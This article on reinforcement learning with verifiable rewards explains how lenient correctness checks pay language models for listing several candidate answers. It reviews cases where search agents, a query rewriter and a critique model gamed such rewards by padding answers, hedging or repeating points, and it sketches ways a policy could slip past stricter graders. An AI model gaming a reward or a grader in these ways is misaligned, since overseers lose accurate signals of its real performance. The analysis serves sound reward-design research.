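# Rewards for reasoning models that do not pay for listing several candidate answers

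## How a correctness check can pay a model for listing several answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a response, and a program or a second model compares it with a known answer. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty checks, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

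Some correctness checks look for the right answer anywhere in the text, so a response that names three possible answers has three chances to match. A model that is unsure of the answer therefore scores higher by listing candidates than by choosing one. Answer listing here means giving several mutually exclusive answers when only one was requested. Researchers have tried or proposed stricter graders, credit that shrinks as the list grows, penalties for wrong answers, and scoring rules taken from forecasting.

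### From a question to an update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for chat models relied on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward to any response with a verifiably correct answer and no reward to other responses. The program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is called the verifier. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response.

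Rewards change the policy through a training algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, the verifier scores each, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every response by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

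The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, while limiting how far the policy moves. DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 responses per question in *DeepSeek-R1*. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

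A response therefore only has to score higher than the other responses to its question. In its version with a reward for the final outcome, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. When a response scores higher because its second candidate matched, the update reinforces the first candidate and the "or" between them as strongly as the second candidate.

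### What the verifier reads, and how it compares

A designer has to decide how much of the response the verifier checks. It can check the whole response. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, gives a reward of 1.0 to any response from which software can parse the true answer, plus 0.1 for good formatting. DeepSeek-AI used a narrower target. Its prompt told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags, and mathematics problems required the final result in a specified format such as a box. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prints a short program that collects every boxed expression, keeps the last one and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer character for character.

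Checkers that look for an answer in one specific place often have a fallback. The evaluator in *SVR* (2026), which trains models to check and refine their own answers, looks for the last box inside the answer block and falls back to the complete response if it finds no usable box there. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses an extractor that accepts a bare number with no label beside it. The paper acknowledges that this could pick up a number that was never meant as the answer, though a manual inspection of the items found no such error.

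This leniency exists because rule-based checkers for mathematics fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because of their language, formatting or notation. A designer who loosens the check to recover those answers may also make it accept responses that list several answers.

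The designer must also decide how the verifier compares the graded text with the reference answer. A containment check accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in that text. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use a search engine, evaluated the finished models partly with such a check, called "Cover Exact Match", but its training reward was based on word overlap. A single-answer check accepts a response only if it commits to exactly one answer and that answer is correct. The exact-match reward in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) works in nearly this way. It gives a reward of 1 only when the answer, after normalisation, is identical to one of the accepted answers, so "1931 or 1932" does not match an accepted answer of either year alone.

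Reading only the answer field does not by itself stop listing, because a containment check on that field still rewards a list inside it. The textbook's program allows any number of boxes, so it does not require the model to commit to one answer, but extra boxes bring no gain because only the last one can earn a reward.

### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose a question asks what year a bridge opened, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.5, 1932 a probability of 0.3 and 1934 a probability of 0.2. Only one year is correct, so the probabilities reflect the model's incomplete information. Suppose also that they are accurate, so that over many questions like this one, the model's most probable answer is right half the time.

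| Response | Containment check, expected reward | Single-answer check, expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 1.0 | 0 |

The middle column is the coverage of each response, meaning the probability that at least one of the listed candidates is correct. Because the candidates exclude one another, coverage is the sum of their probabilities:

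expected reward = coverage = p(first candidate) + p(second candidate) + …

Under a containment check, the expected reward is the sum of the listed answers' probabilities of being correct. Adding an answer never lowers this sum, so a model maximizes its expected reward by listing every answer that has any chance of being right. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a list that contains all the answers in a shorter list matches whenever the shorter one does.

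Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this reward deliberately in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, where they train models to give a fixed number K of candidate answers. They note that when a question has one correct answer, their reward equals pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. (Their separate "coverage" metric is the share of listed answers that are correct, which would average 0.4 for "1931 or 1932".) Listing suits their prompt, which asks for K answers, but it is a problem when the prompt asks for one.

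Under GRPO, the difference in expected reward changes how likely the policy is to give each kind of answer. In a group of 16 responses to the bridge question, five might answer 1931, three 1932 and two 1934, while six list all three years. The containment check accepts the six lists whichever year is right. Averaged over the three possible correct years, weighted by their probabilities, the advantage of a full list is about +0.80 and that of the answer "1931" is about −0.20. In a group of only the ten single answers, "1931" would have averaged +0.20. So once lists are common enough, training makes even the best single answer less likely.

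Nothing in the reward corrects this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that RLVR maximises the probability that the verifier accepts a response, whether or not the response is correct. They also prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted responses from the training record without further information about correctness. Anyone who has decided that a list is a wrong answer can still find the lists by reading the responses, but that decision has to come from outside the verifier.

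A model does not always learn to list answers when the reward favours it. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error exploitable only if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. They report arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start. By that reasoning, the pressure to list should be strongest on hard questions. If a model gives its favourite answer a 95% probability, listing more candidates adds at most 0.05 to its expected reward, whereas listing can add 0.5 on the bridge question. GRPO cannot reinforce lists if the policy never writes one, but Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025),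 in *MaskSearch*, observed a search agent listing answers when it was rewarded for word recall.

### Four behaviours that go by the name of hedging

"Hedging" can mean listing several answers, but also wording an answer vaguely, stating a probability or abstaining. Reward functions score these behaviors very differently.

A vague answer, such as "the early 1930s", makes a single claim that several specific answers would satisfy. *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), which trains models that take images as well as text, instructs its grading model to accept a range that contains the true value, such as "1990-2000" for 1995. Under that rule, "1930-1935" would be certain to earn a reward of 1 on the bridge question, just as the full list would, and a ban on lists would not prevent this.

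A model can state a probability and still give a single answer. For example, "1931, with probability 0.5" gives one year and the chance that it is correct. An ordinary verifier does not score the probability, so the model gets no reward for making it accurate.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", and it earns 0 under either check. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward treats abstaining and answering wrongly alike, which encourages overconfident guessing. On the bridge question, even the weakest guess, 1934, has an expected reward of 0.2, while abstaining earns 0. Evaluations can have the same flaw. *Probing Memes in LLMs* labels some responses "Not Attempted" on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but counts them as incorrect. Some of the later reward designs give a positive reward for abstaining.

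A list can also be the right response, because some questions have several valid answers. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with abdominal pain and fever. The clinician may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and in this example only one of them is the true diagnosis. The clinician may also order a blood count and a urinalysis, and both tests are appropriate. Because the two lists look alike, a verifier can treat them differently only if its designer knew whether each question had one valid answer or several.

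The problem also arises when questions have several valid answers. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) includes a reward that counts how many accepted answers appear word for word in the response and subtracts for those missing. For QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have lists of answers, the subtraction stops once the response contains five accepted answers. Such a task calls for recall, but this component does not penalize wrong answers. Adding guesses can therefore raise this component but never lower it, so any penalty for guessing has to come from another part of the reward.

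### Scoring a stated probability

If a model states a probability, its reward can come from a scoring rule, which takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Let p be the model's true belief that its answer is right and q the probability it states. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected score is

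p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the answer "1931", with p = 0.5, the expected score is 0.25 for stating 0.5, 0.34 for stating 0.8, and 0.5 for stating 1.

Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the expected penalty for the answer "1932", with p = 0.3, would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0. The model would then do best to report a 0% chance of being right, even though its actual estimate is 30%.

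Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out correct, so about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Researchers often measure it by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, as Damani and colleagues do with ten bins. A model can do well on this measure even when its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 10% of the time on the rest is perfectly calibrated overall if it says 0.5 every time. Its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if it instead states 0.9 and 0.1 where each applies.

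A designer who wants to stop rewarding lists may want the model to commit to one answer or to report its uncertainty honestly, and these aims can conflict. A single-answer check rewards commitment, so the best response to the bridge question is "1931" alone, with no hint that it is as likely to be wrong as right. The fullest honest report would give all three years with their probabilities, but a check that demands exactly one answer gives it a reward of 0, the same as a bare list. Rewarding honesty alone can favor a wrong answer over the most likely one. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, "1931, with probability 0.5" has an expected score of 0.25, while "1066, with probability 0" has a perfect score of 0.

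## Search agents that learned to list candidates in the answer field

Researchers have seen this incentive at work mainly in search agents, which are language models that query a search engine, read the results and write a short answer. The answer is usually a name, date or place that can be worded in several acceptable ways, so designers often choose a lenient reward that counts shared words or looks for the reference answer inside a longer one. Three teams that trained search agents report padded or list-like answers, and two other teams report similar behaviour in models that do different work. None of the five counted how many responses contained a list. Their evidence consists of measured lengths and scores, along with remarks without figures, some of which fit the measurements badly.

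### One agent trained with three rewards

The most informative case comes from Wu and colleagues. They first train an agent to use a search tool to fill in one to four names, dates or terms blanked out of each Wikipedia paragraph. They then train it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two pieces of evidence. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that samples 16 responses per question. Half of the reward depends on the response's format and half on the text in its answer field, so naming candidates in the reasoning does not increase the reward.

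Wu and colleagues tried three versions of the answer half of the reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first was token recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear anywhere in the model's answer. For a one-word reference, this only checks whether the answer contains that word. A longer reference also allows partial credit. Extra words never reduce the reward in either case. The second version subtracted a length penalty from the recall score. In the third, a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored the answer 0 or 1.

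The policy trained on plain recall filled its answers with irrelevant information. Its answers became much longer, and a judging model rated them well below those from the other two runs. Adding a length penalty shortened the answers substantially, but the policy still listed candidates, keeping to lengths that drew little penalty. On judged quality, the policy trained with the judge scored 34.71 points above the recall policy and 19.48 above the penalised one, so the length penalty recovered about 15 of the 35 points lost under plain recall.

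Wu and colleagues measured the lengths and scores on a development set over the course of training. They also mention that the agents listed several candidate answers, but they qualify this with "in our observation" and do not report how often it happened.

The choice of judge probably inflated the two gains as well. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the quality scores, and it appears to be the same model that supplied the third reward, so the third policy had been trained to satisfy the model that scored it. The reward prompt also tells the judge to mark answers that list several candidates as incorrect. One of its examples of a wrong answer, to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, includes both daughters along with "Susan" and "Einstein". If the evaluation used the same instructions, a list was marked wrong even when it contained the correct answer. The 34.71-point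 gap would then combine questions on which the recall policy had not found the answer with questions on which it had found the answer but listed it among others. That is a reasonable way to score a search agent, but it makes the gap weak evidence of how much the recall reward reduced searching ability.

Wu and colleagues used the judge in later training but still report their main results in token recall, the metric their first policy learned to inflate.

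### How much listing the length penalty allowed

The penalised reward has three constants, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.2, 8 and 4:

answer reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), 0), 4)

The logarithm is zero when the answer is eight times as long as the reference, and negative when it is shorter than that. The "max" turns negative values into zero, so the penalty starts only beyond eight times the reference length. Each further doubling of the answer's length adds 0.2 to the penalty, until the "min" caps it at 0.8. The table and the figures that follow are calculated from this formula and are not results that Wu and colleagues report.

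| Answer length, as a multiple of the reference | Penalty | Answer reward if the reference is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 128 or more | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A policy can therefore list about eight candidates of the same length as the reference without penalty, or somewhat fewer if commas and the word "or" count towards the length. All three years in the bridge question fit easily within this limit, so the expected answer rewards are the same as under a containment check with no penalty. Adding the format half brings the total to 1.0 for the full list and 0.75 for "1931" alone.

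Adding candidates beyond the eighth lowers the reward only slightly. A ninth lowers it by 0.034, so it is worth adding if it has more than a 3.4% chance of being correct. A sixteenth lowers it by only 0.019, because the penalty grows logarithmically with the length of the list. The penalty is also capped, so an answer of any length that is certain to contain the reference earns at least 0.2. That is more than the expected reward for a list of eight candidates that together have less than a 20% chance of including it.

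Removing the free allowance would not have been enough to stop the policy from listing candidates. Suppose the penalty started as soon as the answer was longer than the reference, and separators did not count. On the bridge question, adding 1932 to 1931 would add 0.2 to the penalty and raise the expected recall by 0.3. Adding 1934 would add a further 0.12 to the penalty and 0.2 to the expected recall. The full list would get an expected reward of 0.68, against 0.5 for the single best answer, so the policy would still do best by listing everything. For the single answer to score higher, the penalty per doubling would have to be more than 0.3, which would also penalize a single answer with a few extra words, such as "It opened in 1931". Wu and colleagues' formula should therefore lead a policy that is unsure of the answer to list candidates, which is the behavior they noticed.

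### A containment reward beside stricter ones

If a containment check makes listing the best policy, a model trained with one should give many answers that contain the reference but are not identical to it. A comparison by Song and colleagues allows a rough test. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a model without prior instruction training, with three answer rewards. Exact match gave +1 if the answer was identical to the reference and −1 otherwise. Cover exact match, the containment check, gave +1 if the answer contained the reference and −1 otherwise. The third reward was the F1 score, a measure of word overlap that falls as an answer gains unneeded words.

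They then tested each model on HotpotQA and two other sets of questions that require several steps of research, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, then the percentage that contained it.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 / 62.0 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 24.8 / 28.0 |
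| Containment | 53.4 / 65.0 | 51.8 / 59.2 | 46.4 / 54.4 |
| F1 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 55.4 / 63.6 | 45.6 / 52.8 |

Song and colleagues remark that the model trained with the containment reward often produced long responses with extraneous information around the correct answer. They give no figures for this, but the table limits how common it could have been. An answer that contains the reference without matching it has something extra, which could be a rival candidate, an explanatory phrase or just a fuller version of a name. Such answers make up 11.6%, 7.4% and 8.0% of the containment-trained model's answers on the three test sets, an average of 9.0%. The average for the F1-trained model is only slightly lower, at 7.6%, even though F1 is supposed to discourage padding.

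At most 46.6% of the containment-trained model's HotpotQA answers can have been lists, including lists in which every candidate was wrong, because the other 53.4% were identical to the reference. The true share is probably far lower. This is a long way from the policy that maximises the reward, which would list candidates on every question where it had any doubt.

It is unclear why the model listed so little. Song and colleagues also subtracted 2 points from any response that broke their format rules, one of which allows only a short final answer in the answer field. They tightened those rules after seeing problems in training, including the lengthy responses. If the runs in the table used the final rules, the containment reward was tested with a partial remedy already in place. The policy may also have rarely written lists to begin with, which would have left little to reinforce in a single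 pass over about 8,000 questions.

The published length curves measure the whole response, including reasoning and searches, so they do not show whether the answer field grew longer. The F1 reward produced the longest responses, but this may only mean that the agent did more research.

Exact match had the opposite problem. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model trained with it scored 29.0% on both measures, so none of its answers contained the reference along with other text. Its accuracy there was about half that of the other two models. Averaged over the three test sets, the share of answers containing the reference was 39.7% after training with exact match, 59.5% with containment and 60.6% with F1. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions. They may be right, since a strict check gives −1 to a correct answer in an unexpected wording, which penalizes the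 policy for good research. But the comparison has only one trained model per reward, and the exact-match model was just three points behind on HotpotQA, so a single bad run could account for much of the difference.

A finding by Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) in *ZEROSEARCH* seems to contradict these results. They train a search agent without a real search engine, using a second language model to write the documents a search might return. In preliminary experiments they rewarded the agent for exact match, but they switched to F1 because it often wrote "excessively long answers" to improve its chance of including the right one.

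Comparing whole strings cannot reward listing several candidates, because the added words make a correct answer fail. Sun and colleagues define exact match this way for their tests, allowing only for text normalisation. They do not say how they computed the reward in their preliminary experiments, and they report no lengths or scores from them.

Most likely, the training reward was a containment check also called "exact match", which would explain the long answers. Song and colleagues' strictly trained model padded its answers less than the others did, which also suggests this. Alternatively, the long answers may have had an unrelated cause, with the motive supplied afterwards. Either way, the remark is poor evidence that policies can exploit strict matching by listing candidates. It is a better reason to check what had to match whenever someone reports an "exact match" reward.

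### A limit on the number of answer fields

An agent can also list candidates across several answer fields. *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guards against this when training a 3-billion-parameter agent that can search by meaning, search by keyword or read a full paragraph. The answer reward is the F1 score, capped at 0.25 if a response has more than ten opening or more than ten closing answer tags. The cap is meant to stop the agent from trying many candidates in one response to "brute-force" the score. The paper presents it as a safeguard and does not report that the agent ever did this, so the cap is evidence only that the designers expected such behavior.

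The cap seems to add little to the rest of the design. When a response contains several answer fields, Gandhi and colleagues score only the last one, so earlier guesses don't increase the chance of a match. A policy could get credit for several candidates only by putting them all in the last field, where they don't raise the tag count and only the F1 score discourages them.

The cap also does not limit other parts of the reward. Out of a maximum of 2.0, the agent can earn up to 0.7 for reading the paragraphs that contain the evidence and 0.15 for finding relevant documents with both search tools. A response that triggers the cap can therefore still score about 1.1. GRPO would reinforce that response if the others in its group had searched badly.

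### Rewritten queries that named several intentions

A related problem arose in a model that writes search queries rather than answers. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that TikTok researchers built for a short-video platform. When someone types a query just after watching a video, the model rewrites the query to make the intended meaning explicit. Nobody can supply a correct rewrite for comparison, so the reward comes from the platform's relevance model, which scores how well a query fits a video. The reward rises when the rewrite scores higher on videos users clicked than on videos they ignored, with a small additional term for videos chosen at random.

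During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model had started adding hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to queries that share words with a video's text. Clicked videos tend to cover more intentions than ignored ones, so the added words raised the scores of clicked videos and barely changed those of ignored ones. The relevance model was acting as a soft containment check, because each extra intention gave the query another chance to match.

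A second flaw was that the system cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens before scoring it, so a rewrite that would have run much longer did not score lower for the extra length.

The remedy was a discount that slightly reduces the reward for rewrites over 25 tokens and multiplies it by 0.98 if the system had to cut the rewrite off. Together, the two factors remove about 3% of the reward for a rewrite that reaches the 30-token limit. To test the discount, Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with it and one without, and evaluated both on the following week. Rewrites averaged 22.89 tokens with the discount and 27.56 without it, and the share that hit the limit was 38% with the discount and 82% without it.

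Such a small discount could have a large effect partly because of how the model is trained. For each query, the system samples 30 rewrites and trains the model to prefer the two with the highest rewards over the two with the lowest. Once the reward gap between a good and a bad rewrite passes a minimum, its size doesn't matter, so a 3% discount can affect training just by moving a long rewrite out of the top two.

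The measurement is controlled, but it covers only length. Wen and colleagues do not count how many rewrites named several intentions before or after the change. One of their results is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. If hedging clauses had been raising the score on clicked videos, that score should have dropped when the discount discouraged them, but it rose from 0.374 to 0.394. Perhaps the model used the space for better wording, or hedging made up only a small part of the excess length. The inspection shows that the model named several intentions, but it is uncertain how much this contributed to its reward.

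### Critiques that multiplied under a recall reward

The last case is a model that judges other models' writing. It reads two responses to a prompt, writes a critique of them and chooses the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that such models often make the right choice for bad reasons. With only two options, a guess is right half the time. In state-of-the-art models, 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic.

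Wang and colleagues first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. They mention this in an appendix on reward hacking (raising a reward without doing the task better) but give no figures.

This is not strictly answer listing, since a response can have several faults and a critic may properly name them all. But as with the QAMPARI reward, an extra guess can raise the reward but not lower it.

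Recall had looked like a good choice before training. Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and tested how well different measures agreed with those labels. Recall over all the human's points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the comparison, agreed best, at 93.9%. The best F1 result was 91.8%, one critique fewer. They chose F1 with a cheaper grader, partly because of what recall had done in training. A test on existing critiques cannot reveal the problem that appeared in training, because no model has yet adapted its writing to the measure.

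F1 worked for longer but eventually failed too. In extended training with F1 and with a learned model that predicted the same reward, the critic began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and its reward for critique quality rose while its choices between responses got worse. F1 is meant to penalise extra points, but it does so only if the grader counts them as wrong. The grader may count a repeated valid point as valid each time, so repetition can raise the share of points that match. Wang and colleagues then instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments before comparing anything else.

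## Graders told to reject responses with several answers

The most direct remedy is a verifier that rejects any response that does not commit to one answer. Such a verifier is awkward to build because a program that compares the answer field with a reference cannot tell that "1931, though some records have 1932" offers two years. In practice, another language model has to read the response, so the remedy depends on how well that model judges.

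### Extracting and counting answers

The textbook program and Gandhi and colleagues keep only the last boxed expression or answer field. This does not remove a list of answers inside that field, so the comparison step still has to reject it.

A verifier can also check how many answers a response gives. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to compare responses with reference answers. They sorted the mistakes of existing judges into more than 30 patterns, labelled each with the correct verdict, and generated about 24,000 training examples from them. In one pattern, which applies only to questions with several parts, a response is incorrect if it has more or fewer final answers than the reference. For example, "1931" alone is incorrect if the question asks for a bridge's opening year and its architect. In another pattern, the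 reference contains several acceptable answers, and a response usually needs only one of them.

Neither pattern fits "1931 or 1932" as a reply to the bridge question, which has one part and one acceptable answer. The closest pattern fails responses that reason at length without reaching a clear answer. Two others cover changes of mind: a response passes if it corrects an early mistake and fails if it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The policy can therefore consider any number of years, provided that it ends on one.

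### Instructions to model judges

Designers who use a general language model as the judge have to put the rule into words, and their wording varies a good deal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) has the most lenient version. Because the models being tested give chatty replies, the judge is told to accept a response if "ANY part" of it agrees with the correct answer. It should reject a response only if it contradicts the correct answer or agrees with a particular wrong answer supplied by the dataset. If the correct answer is 1931, the verdict on "1931 or 1932" therefore depends on which wrong answer is supplied. The list probably passes if that answer is 1934, but if it is 1932, the instructions support both accepting and rejecting the list.

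Ibrahim and colleagues checked the judge against two human raters on 235 responses and found agreement of 90.2% and 86.0%. The raters used the same criteria as the judge, so the check shows that the judge followed the lenient rule fairly well, but not whether the rule was a good one.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, use a much stricter prompt. They study how well models answer when a user reveals a question piece by piece, and use a judge to check whether scoring by word overlap had distorted their results. The judge must reject a response that gives several possible answers "for the same target without choosing one". Extra details are acceptable if they do not change or contradict the answer.

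Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024 in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its grader distinguishes between expressing doubt about an answer and offering several answers. It accepts a response that names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that it would need to double-check, but rejects one that gives the right pair of names and then two other possible pairs. It marks a plain "I don't know" as "not attempted". The judge that Wu and colleagues used as a reward has a similar example about Obama's children and may well be adapted from SimpleQA's grader.

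The table applies the four sets of rules to the bridge question when the correct year is 1931. The verdicts are inferred from the instructions, and a real judge might decide differently.

| Grader | "1931 or 1932" | "Probably 1931, but I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Correct, or unclear if 1932 is the supplied wrong answer | Correct |
| Handa and Azad | Incorrect | Correct |
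| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Probably incorrect, for lack of a clear answer | Correct |

Ibrahim et al. and Handa and Azad used their judges only to evaluate finished models. No model was trained against the judges' prompts, so neither study could show how a policy would adapt to them.

### What a perfect single-answer check rewards

A single-answer check that makes no errors removes the incentive to list several answers. The best response to the bridge question is then "1931", and the best response to any other question with one correct answer is the most probable candidate.

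A grader that rejects responses with several answers does not teach the policy to convey how sure it is, since "certainly 1931" and "probably 1931" get the same reward. A policy that is 95% sure of one answer gets the highest expected reward by giving only that answer, and so does a policy that is 34% sure of one answer and 33% sure of each of two others.

Training can even remove a sign of doubt. Suppose the policy initially answers 1931 with probability 0.5, 1932 with probability 0.3 and 1934 with probability 0.2, in line with its beliefs. Anyone who asked the question repeatedly could see that it was unsure. Its expected reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Always answering 1931 would raise this to 0.5, so the reward favours giving the same answer every time, although the policy has learned nothing new about the bridge.

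### How accurate the judge has to be

Real judges make mistakes, and a simple calculation gives the error rate at which listing becomes worthwhile again. Let r be the chance that the judge accepts a correct single answer, and e the chance that it accepts a list containing the correct answer. Assume that it rejects everything else. A single answer then earns r × p, where p is its probability, and a list earns e × coverage. Listing earns more when

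e / r > p / coverage

On the bridge question, with r = 1, the full list earns more than a single answer only if the judge accepts over half of such lists, so even a fairly careless judge would deter listing. On a question with ten equally likely candidates, the threshold drops to 10%. The same judge can therefore deter listing on most questions and still encourage it on the hardest ones.

A designer would need to know the rate e, but the published accuracy figures do not give it. Liu and colleagues break their results down by type of answer, without a category for responses that list rival candidates. The nearest category is questions with several parts. On a test set built largely from responses on which other judges had disagreed, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 37.0 in that category and the largest CompassVerifier reached 89.2. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct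 with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. These scores are only a rough guide to e, because every part of a multi-part answer can be right, while at most one of several rival candidates can be.

Human annotators reviewed about 5,000 responses on which the automatic judges had disagreed and marked most of them wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that model judges may tend to be too lenient. The finding is weak evidence about lists, because these responses were chosen for the disagreement and could have been wrong for many reasons.

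### Moving the candidates elsewhere

A policy could learn to get around a rule against several answers "for the same target" by giving each answer its own target. It could write "1931 (construction finished), 1932 (first traffic)" and leave the judge to decide which date answers the question. In mathematics, it could write "±2" where the answer is −2, which would pass a check that only counts boxes because it is a single expression in a single box. It could also give a vague answer such as "the early 1930s". These possibilities follow from the rules, but the studies above did not observe them.

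A model can also spread its candidates over several turns. In Handa and Azad's main experiment, a classifier labels a response a "hedge" if it offers several candidates under different hypotheses. Only responses classed as committed answers are scored, so a hedge gets no credit. But a conversation gets the score of its best answer, and it continues after a wrong answer while the user has clues left to reveal. A model that committed to 1931, then 1932, then 1934 would get full credit if any of those years was right. This does little harm when evaluating models that never trained on the score. Used as a training reward, the score would have the same flaw as a containment check, because a model could get credit by listing candidates across several messages.

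*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of models that write long descriptions of images, provides the best evidence of a policy learning to say less. As a baseline, the study trained policies on a single overall quality score from a judging model. The descriptions soon became much shorter. They contained fewer false claims but also left out more of what was in the picture. When the judge had no reference description, the policy's F1 score for the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. An overall score is different from a single-answer check, but under either one a policy can avoid being wrong by being less specific.

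*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the overall score with a list of differences between the policy's image description and a reference. The judge checks each difference against the image, and omissions count as errors. If the judge finds no differences, the description gets a middling reward, so that a short, noncommittal text does not automatically earn a perfect one. The equivalent for short questions would be a rule about how precise an answer must be.

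### Correct answers rejected and nonsense accepted

If model judges are unreliable, a designer might prefer strict code. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based verifiers on a strong open reasoning model's responses to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. The answers the verifiers accepted were almost always correct, but the verifiers rejected many correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4.

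The study's main result is that rule-based verifiers reject an average of 14% of correct responses. That matches the rate for the simplest of the three verifiers, which mainly compares strings. The two that can interpret formulas rejected about 7% and 8%. Rates were far higher outside mathematics, with the three verifiers rejecting between 42% and 65% of correct responses on a dataset that includes physics and finance.

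Such errors can change which answer has the highest expected reward. If the code recognises the most likely answer only half the time, and that answer has a probability of 0.5, its expected reward is 0.25. An answer with a probability of 0.3 that the code always recognises then earns more. The policy may learn to use the notation that the code accepts, which would be harmless, but it may also learn to prefer answers that are easy to parse.

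The effect on training seems to vary widely. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a rule-based verifier, and it scored 8.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When trained with the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier instead, it scored 21.2%. However, they had removed every problem with a whole-number answer, the kind that code checks most easily, from the training set. On a more ordinary mixture of problems, Huang and colleagues found a gap of only 2.3 points, between 55.0% and 57.3% averaged over six benchmarks.

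The better policy in that comparison used a hybrid verifier, in which code judged each response first and a small language model rechecked any that the code rejected. This recovers correct answers in unfamiliar notation, but it works poorly with a rule against lists. The second stage can only turn rejections into acceptances, so if the code rejects "1931 or 1932", the model may still accept it. Judges without special training are prompted to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, with no mention of multiple answers. A designer who wants both a hybrid and a single-answer rule would need to apply the rule after the second stage, as a veto.

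Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second judge by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the responses that the code had rejected, the new judge recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and its acceptances were more accurate, so by the usual tests it was better.

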